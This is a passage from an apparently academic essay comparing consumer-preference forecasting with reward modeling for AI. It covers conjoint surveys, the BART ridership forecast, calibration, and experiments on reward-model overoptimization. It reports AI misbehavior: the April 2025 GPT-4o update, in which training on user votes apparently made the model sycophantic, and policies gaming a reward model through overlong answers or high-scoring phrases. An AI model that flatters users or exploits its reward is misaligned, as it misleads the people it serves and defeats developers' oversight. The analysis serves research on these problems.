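If an annotator overstated every amount by the same factor, the labels would not change, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that person's standard deviation. But suppose a better style is worth $1 to someone and a corrected medical error is worth $5, and they state $1 and $15. Dividing both amounts by the same number still gives the medical correction 15 times the weight of the style, when it should have five times. Such uneven overstatement is plausible, since Schmidt and Bijmolt found a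 larger bias for some types of product than for others.

In one experiment, annotators stated how much they valued improvements on three prompts and said which of two models they preferred, when the models differed only on those prompts. The method that used the stated amounts favored the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for DPO. This shows that the amounts contain information that the order of preference lacks. The experiment does not test for hypothetical bias, because the same annotators supplied both the amounts and the model preferences used as correct answers, and neither had consequences. Whitfill and Slocum had also tried several versions in a pilot and expanded one that looked promising.

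They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the better response in each test pair was better in substance or in style.

| Test | DPO | Training on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, with pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
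| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results match the theory's prediction, with gains on the pairs that annotators valued most and losses on style. But both methods rank responses barely better than chance, and the results depend heavily on the penalty weight β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, training on stated amounts scored 65 percent in the first row and DPO scored 50 percent. With β at 0.25, both scored 34 percent.

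In a simulation with another reward model as the judge, training on the size of each improvement produced about 50 percent more reward than DPO. The sizes were exact, so the simulation shows the benefit of perfect information rather than the benefit of using the amounts people state.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the distribution of the amounts contradicts the Bradley–Terry model, because it has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This argument fails because the model assumes logistic errors within a comparison but allows the true differences in quality across comparisons to have any distribution.

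### The annotator as a paid judge

A good objection to applying any of this research to annotators is that they are not buyers. A diner is the final authority on which dish they want, but an annotator is doing a job and can be wrong. Annotators can also make useful judgments without buying anything. On this view, developers should worry less about hypothetical bias and more about mistakes and unclear instructions.

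Research on paying people for correct judgments partly supports the objection. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023) combined studies of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Across 3,276 participants, payment for correct answers multiplied the odds of answering correctly by 1.40. If half of people would get the question right without payment, about 58 percent would with it. Larger payments did not help more. After correcting for publication bias, a broader meta-analysis by Zuzana Irsova and coauthors found that financial incentives only weakly affect performance in laboratory experiments.

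If annotators mainly struggle because they can't recognize a wrong dose or a false citation, a bonus won't help much. They need expertise, time and tools for checking. Incentives can reduce carelessness, but their effect depends on what they reward. Whitfill and Slocum paid bonuses for agreement with other annotators, and their annotators agreed about 67 percent of the time on a shared test set. Such a bonus discourages random clicking, but it also gives people a reason to guess what others will say. If most annotators prefer polished answers, someone who notices that the polished answer is wrong could lose money by choosing the other one.

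Developers could instead use a random draw, as in the restaurant experiment. An expert would check a few randomly chosen comparisons from each annotator in depth, and the annotator's bonus would depend on the results. Annotators wouldn't know which comparisons would be checked, so they would have a reason to be careful with all of them. In conjoint studies, the benefit of incentives grew with the chance that a choice would count, which suggests checking more than a token number. But the method works only for answers that the expert can judge better than the annotator can.

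People judging answers are more like buyers when they also asked the question, as PRISM participants did. A programmer who picks one of two suggested changes to their own code has even more at stake, because they have to work with the result. Their choice is binding in the same sense as a diner's, although they may make it before the code has run.

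## Field comparisons: forecasts against later behavior

In a field comparison, researchers make a forecast, wait until people can buy the product or use the service, and then check what people did. This is a harder test than an experiment, where a researcher picks the options and the moment even if the choice is binding. An early example is the forecast Daniel McFadden's team made for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before the trains ran.

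### The BART forecast

The team surveyed commuters in 1972, ran a larger survey in 1973 and reinterviewed the same people in 1975, when BART was operating. Nobody in the early surveys had chosen BART, so the forecast had to come from choices among cars, carpools and buses. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, describes the procedure for one such model:

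1. Fit a logit model to the choices of 771 workers, to learn how much each minute and each dollar matters. A minute of walking turned out to count as much as 2.7 minutes aboard a bus.
2. Calculate what a BART trip would involve for each worker, including the fare, the walk, the wait and the time on the train.
3. Guess the value of everything else about BART, since the data contain no information on it. Train assumed that BART reached on foot was like a bus reached on foot, and that BART reached by car was like a bus reached by car.
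4. Add the BART options to the logit formula and average the predicted probabilities over all the workers.

Officials forecast that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, says this forecast was loosely based on calculations with the older zone-based models, plus "a dollop of BART boosterism". His own team forecast 6.3 percent, and the actual share was 6.2 percent. Train's test of a pre-BART model had a different result.

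| Way of getting to work | McFadden: forecast | McFadden: actual | Train: forecast | Train: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 12.3% | 6.8% |

McFadden doesn't say which version of the model produced the 6.3 percent forecast, but Train mentions that reasonable forecasts were difficult to get and that he had compared several specifications. McFadden says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". The team overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, so it gave too little importance to reaching BART by car or bus. It also expected too many people to stay on the bus. Overestimating walking raised the BART forecast, and the other two errors lowered it.

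The errors in Train's test did not cancel. His model predicted that 7.5 percent of workers would walk to BART, but 0.6 percent did. It predicted that 3.9 percent would drive to a station, but 5.2 percent did.

Luck probably also contributed to McFadden's close match. The 0.6 percent in Train's data was four people, so his sample had about 635 workers. In a sample of that size, a share of 6 percent has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. If McFadden's figures came from a similar number of people, the survey would not have been precise enough to distinguish a forecast of 6.3 percent from one of 5 or 7, though it could easily have ruled out the official 15 percent.

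Train looked for the cause of his model's errors. Plain logit, which treated five similar kinds of public transport as independent options (the red-bus problem), overpredicted the use of public transport by 37 percent. Two models that grouped the five together still overpredicted it by 35 and 22 percent, so the red-bus problem did not explain all of the error. Some of the data were also wrong. The walking times for 1975 came from a plan for 1980 that included bus lines nobody had built yet, so the bus stops seemed closer than they were.

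The main problem was the guess in step 3. When Train refitted the model to choices made after BART opened, BART reached on foot was significantly less attractive than a bus reached on foot with the same times and costs. Something that the model's variables didn't capture put people off. No analysis of the earlier choices could have revealed this, because walking to BART wasn't yet an option.

Melvin Webber, who worked on a separate study of BART's effects, wrote in ACCESS Magazine that BART had expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400. As far as he knew, few later forecasts for rail systems in other cities came close to the actual numbers, although McFadden's models were available to everyone. Webber doesn't say how many of those forecasters used such models, so this is better evidence about the people who commission forecasts than about the method. The size of the error also depends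 on when the forecast is checked, since by 2002 BART was carrying about 313,000 trips per weekday, more than the forecast for 1975, after it had added lines and its district's population had grown by 34 percent.

### Supermarket sales

Products already on the market make for an easier test. Orme and Heft (1999), in *Predicting Actual Sales with CBC* (choice-based conjoint), interviewed 600 shoppers in five grocery stores. Each shopper answered 15 questions about one of three kinds of product, with pictures of the packages and prices up to 25 percent above or below the average. Orme and Heft then compared the predicted market shares with a year of checkout data from the same stores.

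| Model | Average error in market share |
|---|---|
| Same part-worths for everyone | 4.7 points |
| Same, with a separate price effect for each brand | 3.9 points |
| Six groups of shoppers with different part-worths | 3.1 points |
| Separate part-worths for each shopper | 2.9 points |

The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual shares. Allowing for differences between shoppers helped more than adding interactions, and the improvement over the simplest model was statistically significant. Orme and Heft had expected to adjust the scale of the utilities but found no need to, perhaps because shoppers give a survey question about groceries as much thought as they give the choice in a store. In the smartwatch study, by contrast, the scale fell by more than half between the text-only survey and the later task.

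The conditions were favorable because the respondents were customers of the same stores and knew the products, and each category had at most six brands. Orme and Heft dropped 45 of the 156 weeks of sales data because prices had just changed. In one category, shoppers stocked up so much during promotions that sales rose as much as sixfold. In another, premium and discount brands had very different amounts of shelf space, so Orme and Heft modeled the two groups separately. These decisions make sense for testing whether a survey measures steady demand, but a store ordering stock can't leave out promotion weeks.

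For *A Comparison of Choice Experiments and Actual Grocery Store Behavior*, Hudson, Gallardo and Hanson set the prices of freshwater prawns in early 2004 at a suburban Memphis supermarket that had not sold them before. Over the same weeks, they mailed a survey to 2,000 local residents and got 523 usable replies. The survey asked people to choose among prawns, shrimp, lobster and none of these at various prices.

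| Product | Predicted share (range over four models) | Actual share | Actual, without Valentine's Day weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prawns | 17–27% | 12% | 15% |
| Shrimp | 49–79% | 42% | 51% |
| Lobster | 4–23% | 45% | 34% |

The survey overestimated demand for the new product, but the difference was not statistically significant once Hudson and colleagues excluded the holiday weekend. Its forecast for lobster, a familiar product, was much worse. The probit model fitted the survey answers best and had the smallest forecast errors for shrimp and lobster, but the largest for prawns.

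Real sales can also be a poor measure. The store sold only 36 pounds of prawns in the five-week test. It sold 14 pounds in the week with the lowest price, $5.99, and 13 pounds in the week with the highest, $13.99. Anyone using only these data might conclude that price hardly matters.

### New products

Before a music streaming service launched, Nils Wlömert and Felix Eggers gave each of 2,679 music consumers one of four conjoint surveys. They contacted them again five months after the launch to find out who had signed up. *Predicting new service adoption with conjoint analysis* compares the standard survey with an incentive-aligned one, a "dual-response" one and a combination of the two. In a dual-response survey, people first pick the best option and then say separately whether they would actually buy it. Incentive alignment and the dual-response question each improved predictions of who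 signed up, but combining them brought no further improvement. The dual-response question is easier to use for a product that doesn't exist yet, because it needs no reward.

In *CBC vs. ACBC*, Chapman, Alford and colleagues describe how Microsoft was about to launch a computer accessory, product A, when a competitor released product B with a better specification at the same price. Microsoft decided it would upgrade A if fewer than 25 percent of people would choose it over B. The researchers gave 400 people both a standard conjoint survey and an adaptive one, then let 100 of them pick one of the two products for free, and six months later they had sales figures.

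| Source | Share choosing A over B |
|---|---|
| Standard survey | 43.5% |
| Adaptive survey | 33.0% |
| Free offer | 53% |
| Sales | 34.6% |

Every method led to the right answer to Microsoft's question, since all the figures are above 25 percent, and the adaptive survey's estimate was very close to the sales figure. But both surveys were poor at predicting individuals. The standard survey predicted 56 of the 100 free choices correctly and the adaptive survey 53, when about 49 would have matched by chance. On a holdout question within the survey, the standard survey had correctly predicted the answers of 70.5 percent of respondents. A model can therefore predict market shares accurately while being wrong about many individuals, as long as its errors in opposite directions cancel out.

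The free offer involved a real choice, but its result was furthest from the sales figure. Chapman and colleagues suggest that people may choose differently when a product is free, or that some may have already owned one of the two. The offer also described the products in more detail than the surveys did. Sales depend on advertising and on which shops stock a product, while the team wanted to measure preference with those factors equal. With only one pair of products, nobody can tell how much of the adaptive survey's success was luck.

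### The tests nobody publishes

Few studies like these are public. Companies had used conjoint analysis for about 30 years, but Orme and Heft knew of few studies that showed it predicting actual sales. They blame secrecy, since the companies that own the data have no real incentive to publish. They doubt that the method fails in practice, because then it would not have stayed so popular. Its popularity is weak evidence, however, because a company that launches one version of a product never learns how the others would have sold, and so can be satisfied with a forecasting method that is no better than a simpler one.

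Selective publication can make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose ten companies test their forecasts, and five are off by 3 points and five by 12. If only the first five publish, the average published error is 3 points, but a new client should expect an error of 7.5. Orme worked for Sawtooth, the conjoint-software company that published the study. Unfavorable results are sometimes published too, as in the seafood and accessory studies.

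### Combining survey answers with purchases

Surveys and sales data have complementary weaknesses, so researchers have looked for ways to use both. A survey can include features that nobody sells yet, but people may not buy what they say they would. Sales data record actual purchases, but the products on the market differ in too few ways. If every minivan with a navigation system also has a rear-view camera, sales data can't show which feature buyers wanted.

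The usual method assumes that people have the same part-worths in both settings but may choose more consistently in one of them. In the random utility model, this gives

U(survey) = V + ε

U(market) = μ · V + ε

where V is the sum of the part-worths and μ is the scale of market choices relative to survey choices. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of all the survey answers and all the purchases, and looks for the part-worths and the μ that make the product as large as possible. Each part-worth then depends mostly on whichever source has more information about it.

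Here is an invented example, with part-worths estimated from each source on its own:

| Feature | Survey | Market |
|---|---|---|
| $100 off the price | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Bigger battery | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Folding screen | 1.6 | Not on sale |

Both market values are half the survey values, so μ is 0.5 and the folding screen should have a part-worth of 0.8 in the market. The screen is worth $200 to buyers on either scale. If the battery's market value were 0.1 instead of 0.6, no single μ would fit both features. That would suggest that people make different trade-offs in shops than in the survey, and the survey's figure for the folding screen would be suspect too.

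*Reality Check* (Feit, Beltramo and Feinberg, 2010) extended the method to cases where the survey respondents and the buyers are different people. Earlier versions required the same people in both data sets, or two random samples of the same population. The new version assumes only that people with the same characteristics, such as having children or caring about the warranty, have the same preferences on average in both data sets. The survey respondents can then be older than the buyers, for example, without distorting the results. When one data set lacks a characteristic, the model infers it from the person's choices and from the other data set.

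They applied this to minivans, using the actual purchases of 6,870 buyers and a General Motors survey in which 199 people each made 12 choices. The table shows results from a 2008 draft of the study. Each figure is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the minivans people chose.

| Model | Held-out purchases | Survey choices |
|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 7.0% | 39.0% |
| Both sources, same average preferences | 8.6% | 39.1% |
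| Both sources, preferences linked to characteristics | 11.7% | 37.8% |

There were 12 minivans on the market, so giving each an equal chance would score 8.3 percent. The survey-only model scored below that when predicting purchases, although it did better than chance on the survey's own questions. The full combined model predicted purchases much better and lost little accuracy on the survey.

The biggest corrections were to the brand part-worths. Those for styling and price hardly changed except in scale, but people's attitudes to brands in the survey differed from how they treated them when shopping. Feit and colleagues suggest that shoppers collect information about specific vehicles and no longer rely on general impressions. The test used held-out buyers, but they chose from the same minivans in the same year as the buyers used to fit the model, so it doesn't show how well the model would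 predict sales of a new minivan.

### Why matching today's market is not enough

It takes less work to fit the model to the survey alone and then adjust it until it reproduces current market shares, which is called calibration. The analyst can multiply all the utilities by a constant, or add a separate constant to each product's utility to account for things like advertising and shelf space.

Different adjustments can fit the current market equally well but give different forecasts for a new product. Suppose a survey gives phone A a utility of 1 and phone B a utility of 0, which implies that 73 percent of buyers choose A. The actual figure is 62 percent, so A's utility should be 0.5. The analyst can correct it by halving every utility or by subtracting 0.5 from A alone. If the company then plans phone C, which has a utility of 2 in the survey, the first adjustment lowers C's utility to 1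 and the second leaves it at 2.

| Adjustment | A's share today | C's share after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every utility | 62% | 51% |
| Subtract 0.5 from A | 62% | 74% |

Today's sales can't show which forecast is better. The first is right if the survey exaggerated all differences, and the second is right if A has bad advertising. Phone C may also need its own constant, but it has no sales from which to estimate one. Train had the same problem with BART and used the constant for buses. *Stated choice for transportation demand management models* describes a similar problem with scale when an option is new, because there are no real decisions to compare with the hypothetical ones.

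Chapman and colleagues' data show how calibration can go wrong. The researchers simulated a market of four products and multiplied the utilities by the number that made the best-selling product's simulated share match its actual share. That number was 0.28 for the standard survey and 0.14 for the adaptive one.

| Product | Actual share | Standard survey | Same, calibrated | Adaptive survey | Same, calibrated |
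|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best seller | 40.1% | 51.1% | 40.3% | 63.6% | 40.3% |
| A | 14.1% | 28.5% | 28.2% | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| B | 26.6% | 12.2% | 17.2% | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Fourth product | 19.2% | 8.2% | 14.3% | 3.1% | 16.4% |

Calibration reduced the average error for the three products other than the best seller from 13.3 to 9.5 points with the standard survey, and from 9.4 to 7.5 with the adaptive one. But it moved the adaptive survey's forecast for A, the product Microsoft was launching, from nearly right to 11 points too high. Calibration with such small multipliers mainly makes the shares more equal. Someone who knew only the best seller's share and divided the rest equally among the other three would have been off by 4.4 points on average, less than with either calibrated survey.

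*Product Launches with New Attributes* (Ellickson, Lovett and Ranjan, 2019) uses a more ambitious design, combining a conjoint survey with a detailed panel of repeated purchases by a random sample of the target population. The purchases show how people respond to features already on the market, and the survey covers features that aren't. Adding the purchase data improved the survey's predictions of what people bought months later. But the part-worths of the new features still come from the survey, so the forecast can still be too high if people are more enthusiastic about novelty in a survey than in a shop.

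A reward model calibrated on current outputs has the same limitation. Developers can check that its scores match users' reactions to the answers a chatbot gives today. But once training changes the policy, the answers may differ in ways that those users had no chance to react to, just as commuters had no chance to react to the walk to a BART station before BART opened.

### Votes, edits and return visits

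Companies that run AI systems have behavioral data of their own. Users rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, ask for another answer, edit a draft before sending it, keep or delete suggested code, and come back the next day or cancel their subscriptions. These signals come from people with real questions, so they avoid some of the problems with paid annotators. They also cover what users ask about now, while a set of annotated comparisons gets out of date.

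Each signal also depends on things other than the quality of the answer. Suppose 1,000 people get a confident answer that contains a mistake, and 200 of them notice it. If 5 percent of each group vote, and those who noticed click thumbs-down while the others click thumbs-up, the answer gets 40 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 80 percent. More votes would make that estimate more precise but would not correct for the people who missed the mistake.

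Return visits are closer to repeat purchases, but they are hard to interpret. Someone may stay away because one answer solved the problem, or come back because the last answer didn't work. Edits are more specific, because they show which part of an answer the user rejected. If a programmer still uses suggested code a month later, that is stronger evidence of its value than the click that accepted it. But people only fix the mistakes they find, and a user who rewrites a paragraph may have changed their mind about what they wanted.

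The minivan method suggests a way to combine such signals with annotators' judgments. A developer could assume one reward r behind both and give each source its own scale. The probability of a thumbs-up among users who vote would then be

P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[a + μ · r(x, y)]))

where a allows for how generous voters are in general and μ for how closely their votes follow the reward. Annotators' comparisons would depend on the same r through the ordinary two-option formula.

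This works if votes are a noisier measure of what the annotators judge, but it fails if the two groups want different things. If users reward flattery and expert annotators penalize it, no single reward fits both, and the estimate will be closer to the preferences of whichever group supplied more data. General Motors had about 2,400 survey choices and used a similar number of purchases for estimation, so neither source could dominate the estimate. A popular chatbot, however, can collect millions of votes for every few thousand expert comparisons. The developer then has to decide which group's judgment of flattery to use, because that choice can't be made statistically.

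### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the new version was sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it.

OpenAI later explained that the update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially thought that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

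Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, while the reward from votes scores it 3 points higher. If votes have a weight of 20 percent, the flattering answer's total is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, and training discourages it. With a weight of 30 percent, the total is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = +0.2, and training encourages it. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse what the policy learns, even if both reward models stay exactly the same. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's explanation is about several changes at once, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the votes.)

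Before the full launch, OpenAI had tested the update on real users in its usual A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new model and compare votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, the results were positive. Some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but the company launched it because users in the A/B tests liked it. The testers had been told to look at tone and style, but their instructions did not specifically mention sycophancy.

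The A/B test was a field comparison, and it may well have measured users' immediate reactions correctly. But thumbs-up votes were now part of both the training reward and the test. If people vote for flattery, a model trained on votes will flatter more and do better in a test that counts votes. Such a test can detect a model that users immediately dislike. To find out whether votes are a good guide, a developer needs other evidence, such as reports from the testers whose doubts OpenAI set aside.

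OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to change how it collects feedback and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

### Is behavior the right standard?

A sales forecast predicts what people will buy, so the right test is what they actually buy. If people buy a phone they later regret, the forecast should still count the sale. Developers use a reward model differently, to decide what the policy should do for people.

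In his work on travel, McFadden notes that drivers are more sensitive to costs they pay on the spot, such as parking, than to indirect ones, such as their car's loss in value. Suppose driving to work costs $6 in fuel and parking and $4 in lost value, and the train costs $8. A commuter who overlooks the lost value will drive, and a ridership forecast should predict that. A friend giving advice should count all $10 and recommend the train, if the trips are otherwise equally good, but a reward model trained only on commuters' choices would recommend driving.

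Economists often reply that markets discipline such mistakes because someone will exploit the people who make them, but McFadden thinks this happens only in some markets, such as finance. He expects mistakes to be most common when options are unfamiliar or some of their attributes are hidden. Many questions to a chatbot fit that description. People usually ask about a rash or a contract because they can't judge the answer themselves, and they may never find out if it was wrong.

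Letting experts overrule users also has risks. Users know what they were trying to do, whether the program ran and how much detail they had time to read, while an expert annotator has to guess. Experts may also mistake their own tastes for users' interests. A developer who dismisses every popular feature as a user weakness could end up with a chatbot that lectures people. Users' behavior deserves the most weight where they find out quickly whether an answer worked, as they often do with code, and less where the harm is delayed or invisible.

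Waiting longer before measuring helps with some of this. The streaming study's follow-up came after five months, when people had had time to try the service and decide whether it was worth the money. A developer could similarly ask users, a few weeks after they followed a piece of advice, whether they were glad they had. Many won't answer, and those who do may not know what would have happened otherwise. Measuring long-term satisfaction also won't fully prevent sycophancy, because someone a chatbot has flattered for months may be very satisfied with it. To correct for sycophancy, a developer needs a measure of how the advice turned out that doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

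## Optimization experiments: choosing the option the model scores highest

Searching for the highest score favors options that the model overrates. A company searching for its best product, or a developer training a policy against a reward model, therefore relies on predictions that are less accurate than the model's average prediction.

### How much of a winning score is error

Suppose the options' true values and the model's errors are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each score is the sum of the two, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Because true value and error have the same variance, each contributes half of the winning score on average, and the winner's true value averages only 1.25. With 1,000 options,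 the highest score averages 4.58 and the winner's true value averages 2.29.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With both means at zero, it is

expected true value = score · var(true value) / [var(true value) + var(error)]

Hierarchical Bayes uses the same fraction to shrink part-worths toward the population mean. The table shows the formula's results for models with different amounts of error.

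| Error variance | Random pairs ranked correctly | Best of 16: score | Best of 16: true value | Best of 1,000: score | Best of 1,000: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 1.97 | 1.58 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 65% | 3.95 | 0.79 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

The least accurate model gives the highest score to the option it picks, and that option has the lowest true value of all the models' picks. A high final score is therefore poor evidence that the search went well. Searching more options still helps, since in every row the top-scoring option of 1,000 has a higher true value than the top-scoring option of 16.

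If the error variance is the same for every option, shrinking the scores corrects the forecast but doesn't change which option wins. If the error variance differs between options, the winner can change. An option with a score of 4 and an error variance of 3 has an expected true value of 1, while one with a score of 3 and an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 2.4.

### Why true value can fall

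If the errors are normally distributed, more searching brings smaller gains than the scores predict, but it never makes the expected result worse. More searching can make the expected result worse if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

In an extreme example, a reward model scores every answer exactly right except for one in 1,000, which contains a phrase that earns a score of 10 regardless of the answer's quality. The true values are again standard normal.

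| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one has the phrase | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.00 |

Choosing the answer the model scores highest out of 10,000 does no better than picking one at random. Yet the model ranks 99.9 percent of random pairs correctly, so it would look almost perfect in a holdout test.

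True value can also fall without rare errors if the model is wrong in a direction that the policy can follow. Suppose an answer of x hundred words has a true value of 2x − x²/4, which peaks at 400 words. The annotators saw answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and the model fitted a straight line to those three points.

| Length in words | Model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
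| 200 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| 300 | 3.83 | 3.75 |
| 400 | 4.83 | 4.00 |
| 800 | 8.83 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 10.83 | −5.00 |

Best-of-N sampling can only find a rare phrase if the policy happens to write it. Reinforcement learning can make answers longer gradually, because each slightly longer answer earns a slightly higher score. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In the GPT-4o update, slightly more flattering answers may likewise have earned slightly higher scores.

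### Optimizing a product line

Marketing's nearest equivalent is product-line optimization. A company estimates part-worths from a conjoint survey, then searches by computer for the set of products with the highest predicted revenue. The search itself works well. *Optimizing Product Line Designs* (Belloni, Freund and colleagues, 2008) calculated the true optimum for several problems and found that a number of practical search methods consistently reached it or came close.

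The quality of the optimum, however, depends on the accuracy of the part-worths. In a simulation by the same team, a firm that designed its product line from part-worths with added measurement error earned 2 to 5 percent less revenue than it had predicted, according to *Robust Product Line Design* (Bertsimas and Mišić, 2016).

Bertsimas and Mišić studied how much less a product line could earn under other plausible models than under the one used to choose it. They used a survey in which 330 people each compared 16 pairs of laptop bags. Nine optional features and seven possible prices made 3,584 possible bags, from which the company wanted to choose a line of five to sell against three competing bags. Ordinary optimization picks the line that earns the most under one estimated model. Robust optimization calculates each line's revenue under a set of plausible models and picks the line with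 the highest worst-case revenue.

They built a set of 100 plausible models, estimating each from 330 survey respondents drawn at random with repeats allowed. For a logit model with eight customer segments, the ordinary line had a predicted revenue of $67.02 per customer, but this fell 23 percent to $51.60 under the least favorable of the 100 models. The robust line's worst case was $58.15, which is 13 percent higher. With a single segment, the ordinary line lost less than 6 percent in the worst case, and the robust line did only 0.5 percent better. Worst-case losses were generally larger for more flexible models, because their estimates depend more on who happened to be in the sample.

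Model type mattered even more. Bertsimas and Mišić fitted three models to the survey and designed a line of bags for each. One was a first-choice model, in which every respondent buys the bag with the highest utility, and the others were logit models with 3 and 12 segments. The table shows predicted revenue per customer.

| Line designed for | If first-choice is right | If 3 segments is right | If 12 segments is right |
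|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice | $72.82 | $55.74 | $56.39 |
| 3 segments | $40.98 | $65.34 | $61.32 |
| 12 segments | $48.49 | $62.93 | $65.80 |
| All three (robust) | $63.69 | $63.43 | $63.38 |

Each ordinary line looks best under the model that selected it and earns 23 to 37 percent less under the least favorable of the other models. The robust line earns about $63 under all three models. It shares some bags with the ordinary lines, so it is partly a blend of them.

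These are calculated revenues, not sales, and the worst case is not what usually happens. With eight segments, the robust line's average revenue over the 100 models was lower than the ordinary line's. Wang and Gutierrez (2022) warn in *Robust Product Line Design by Protecting the Downside While Minding the Upside* that designing for the worst case can mean giving up large opportunities. An alternative is to minimize the largest regret, where regret is the gap between a line's revenue and the best revenue possible under the model that turns out to be right. By that standard, the robust line in the table is hardly better than the first-choice line. Its largest regret, which occurs if the first-choice model is right, is $9.13, compared with $9.60 for the first-choice line.

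Other studies tested robust designs on data not used to create them. Wang and Curry (2012), in *A robust approach to the share-of-choice product design problem*, aimed for products that as many people as possible would choose. Their designs appealed to significantly more people outside the sample than designs from earlier methods. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, protected revenue against shifts in buyers' utilities. If a bag's utility to a buyer is only 0.1 higher than that of buying nothing, a drop of 0.2 loses the sale, but a bag with an advantage of 1 still sells. Their method therefore favors cheaper products that buyers prefer to buying nothing by a wide margin. In a partly simulated case study, product lines that gave buyers more value in the estimation data also earned more revenue outside it.

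### Searching bags and searching texts

There are about 5 quadrillion ways to choose a product line of five bags from 3,584, but the model used to score them has only a few part-worths that can be wrong. If part-worths add and each of the nine features' part-worths is off by at most 0.1, a bag's utility can be off by at most 0.9, apart from errors in the value of price. All the bags share these few errors, so searching through more bags soon stops producing larger errors in utility.

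A policy searches among possible texts. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that the number of these texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. A vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and answers of 100 pieces give 10⁵⁰⁰ texts. Nearly all of them are gibberish that no policy would write, but a neural network's errors on the rest have no simple upper limit. Pan and colleagues add that training moves the policy further from the reward model's data, so the reward model has to extrapolate rather than interpolate.

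A manager can also look at all five bags and ask customers about them before the company makes any, but people can check only a sample of what a trained policy writes.

### The overoptimization experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure in detail how true quality changes as a policy optimizes a reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and treated the gold model's score as true quality.

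They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model. This is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes an answer than the starting model does. For best-of-N sampling it is roughly

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

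best-of-N: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·ln d)

Here β is a fitted number, not the penalty weight. In both curves, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2.5, when choosing from about 1,400 answers, and the whole gain is gone at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 answers. It still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it with up to 60,000.

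Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could be optimized further against them before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same gold score, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimization across the two methods.

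Gao and colleagues connect α with ordinary selection error, which makes true quality lag behind the score. They attribute β mainly to answers unlike the training data, where the proxy's scores stop tracking the gold model's.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, and they don't capture any difference between the gold model and people. Gao and colleagues say the results might not transfer to human judgments, and one reason they give is that reward models tend to make similar mistakes. They did not expect their policies to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

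### Later results

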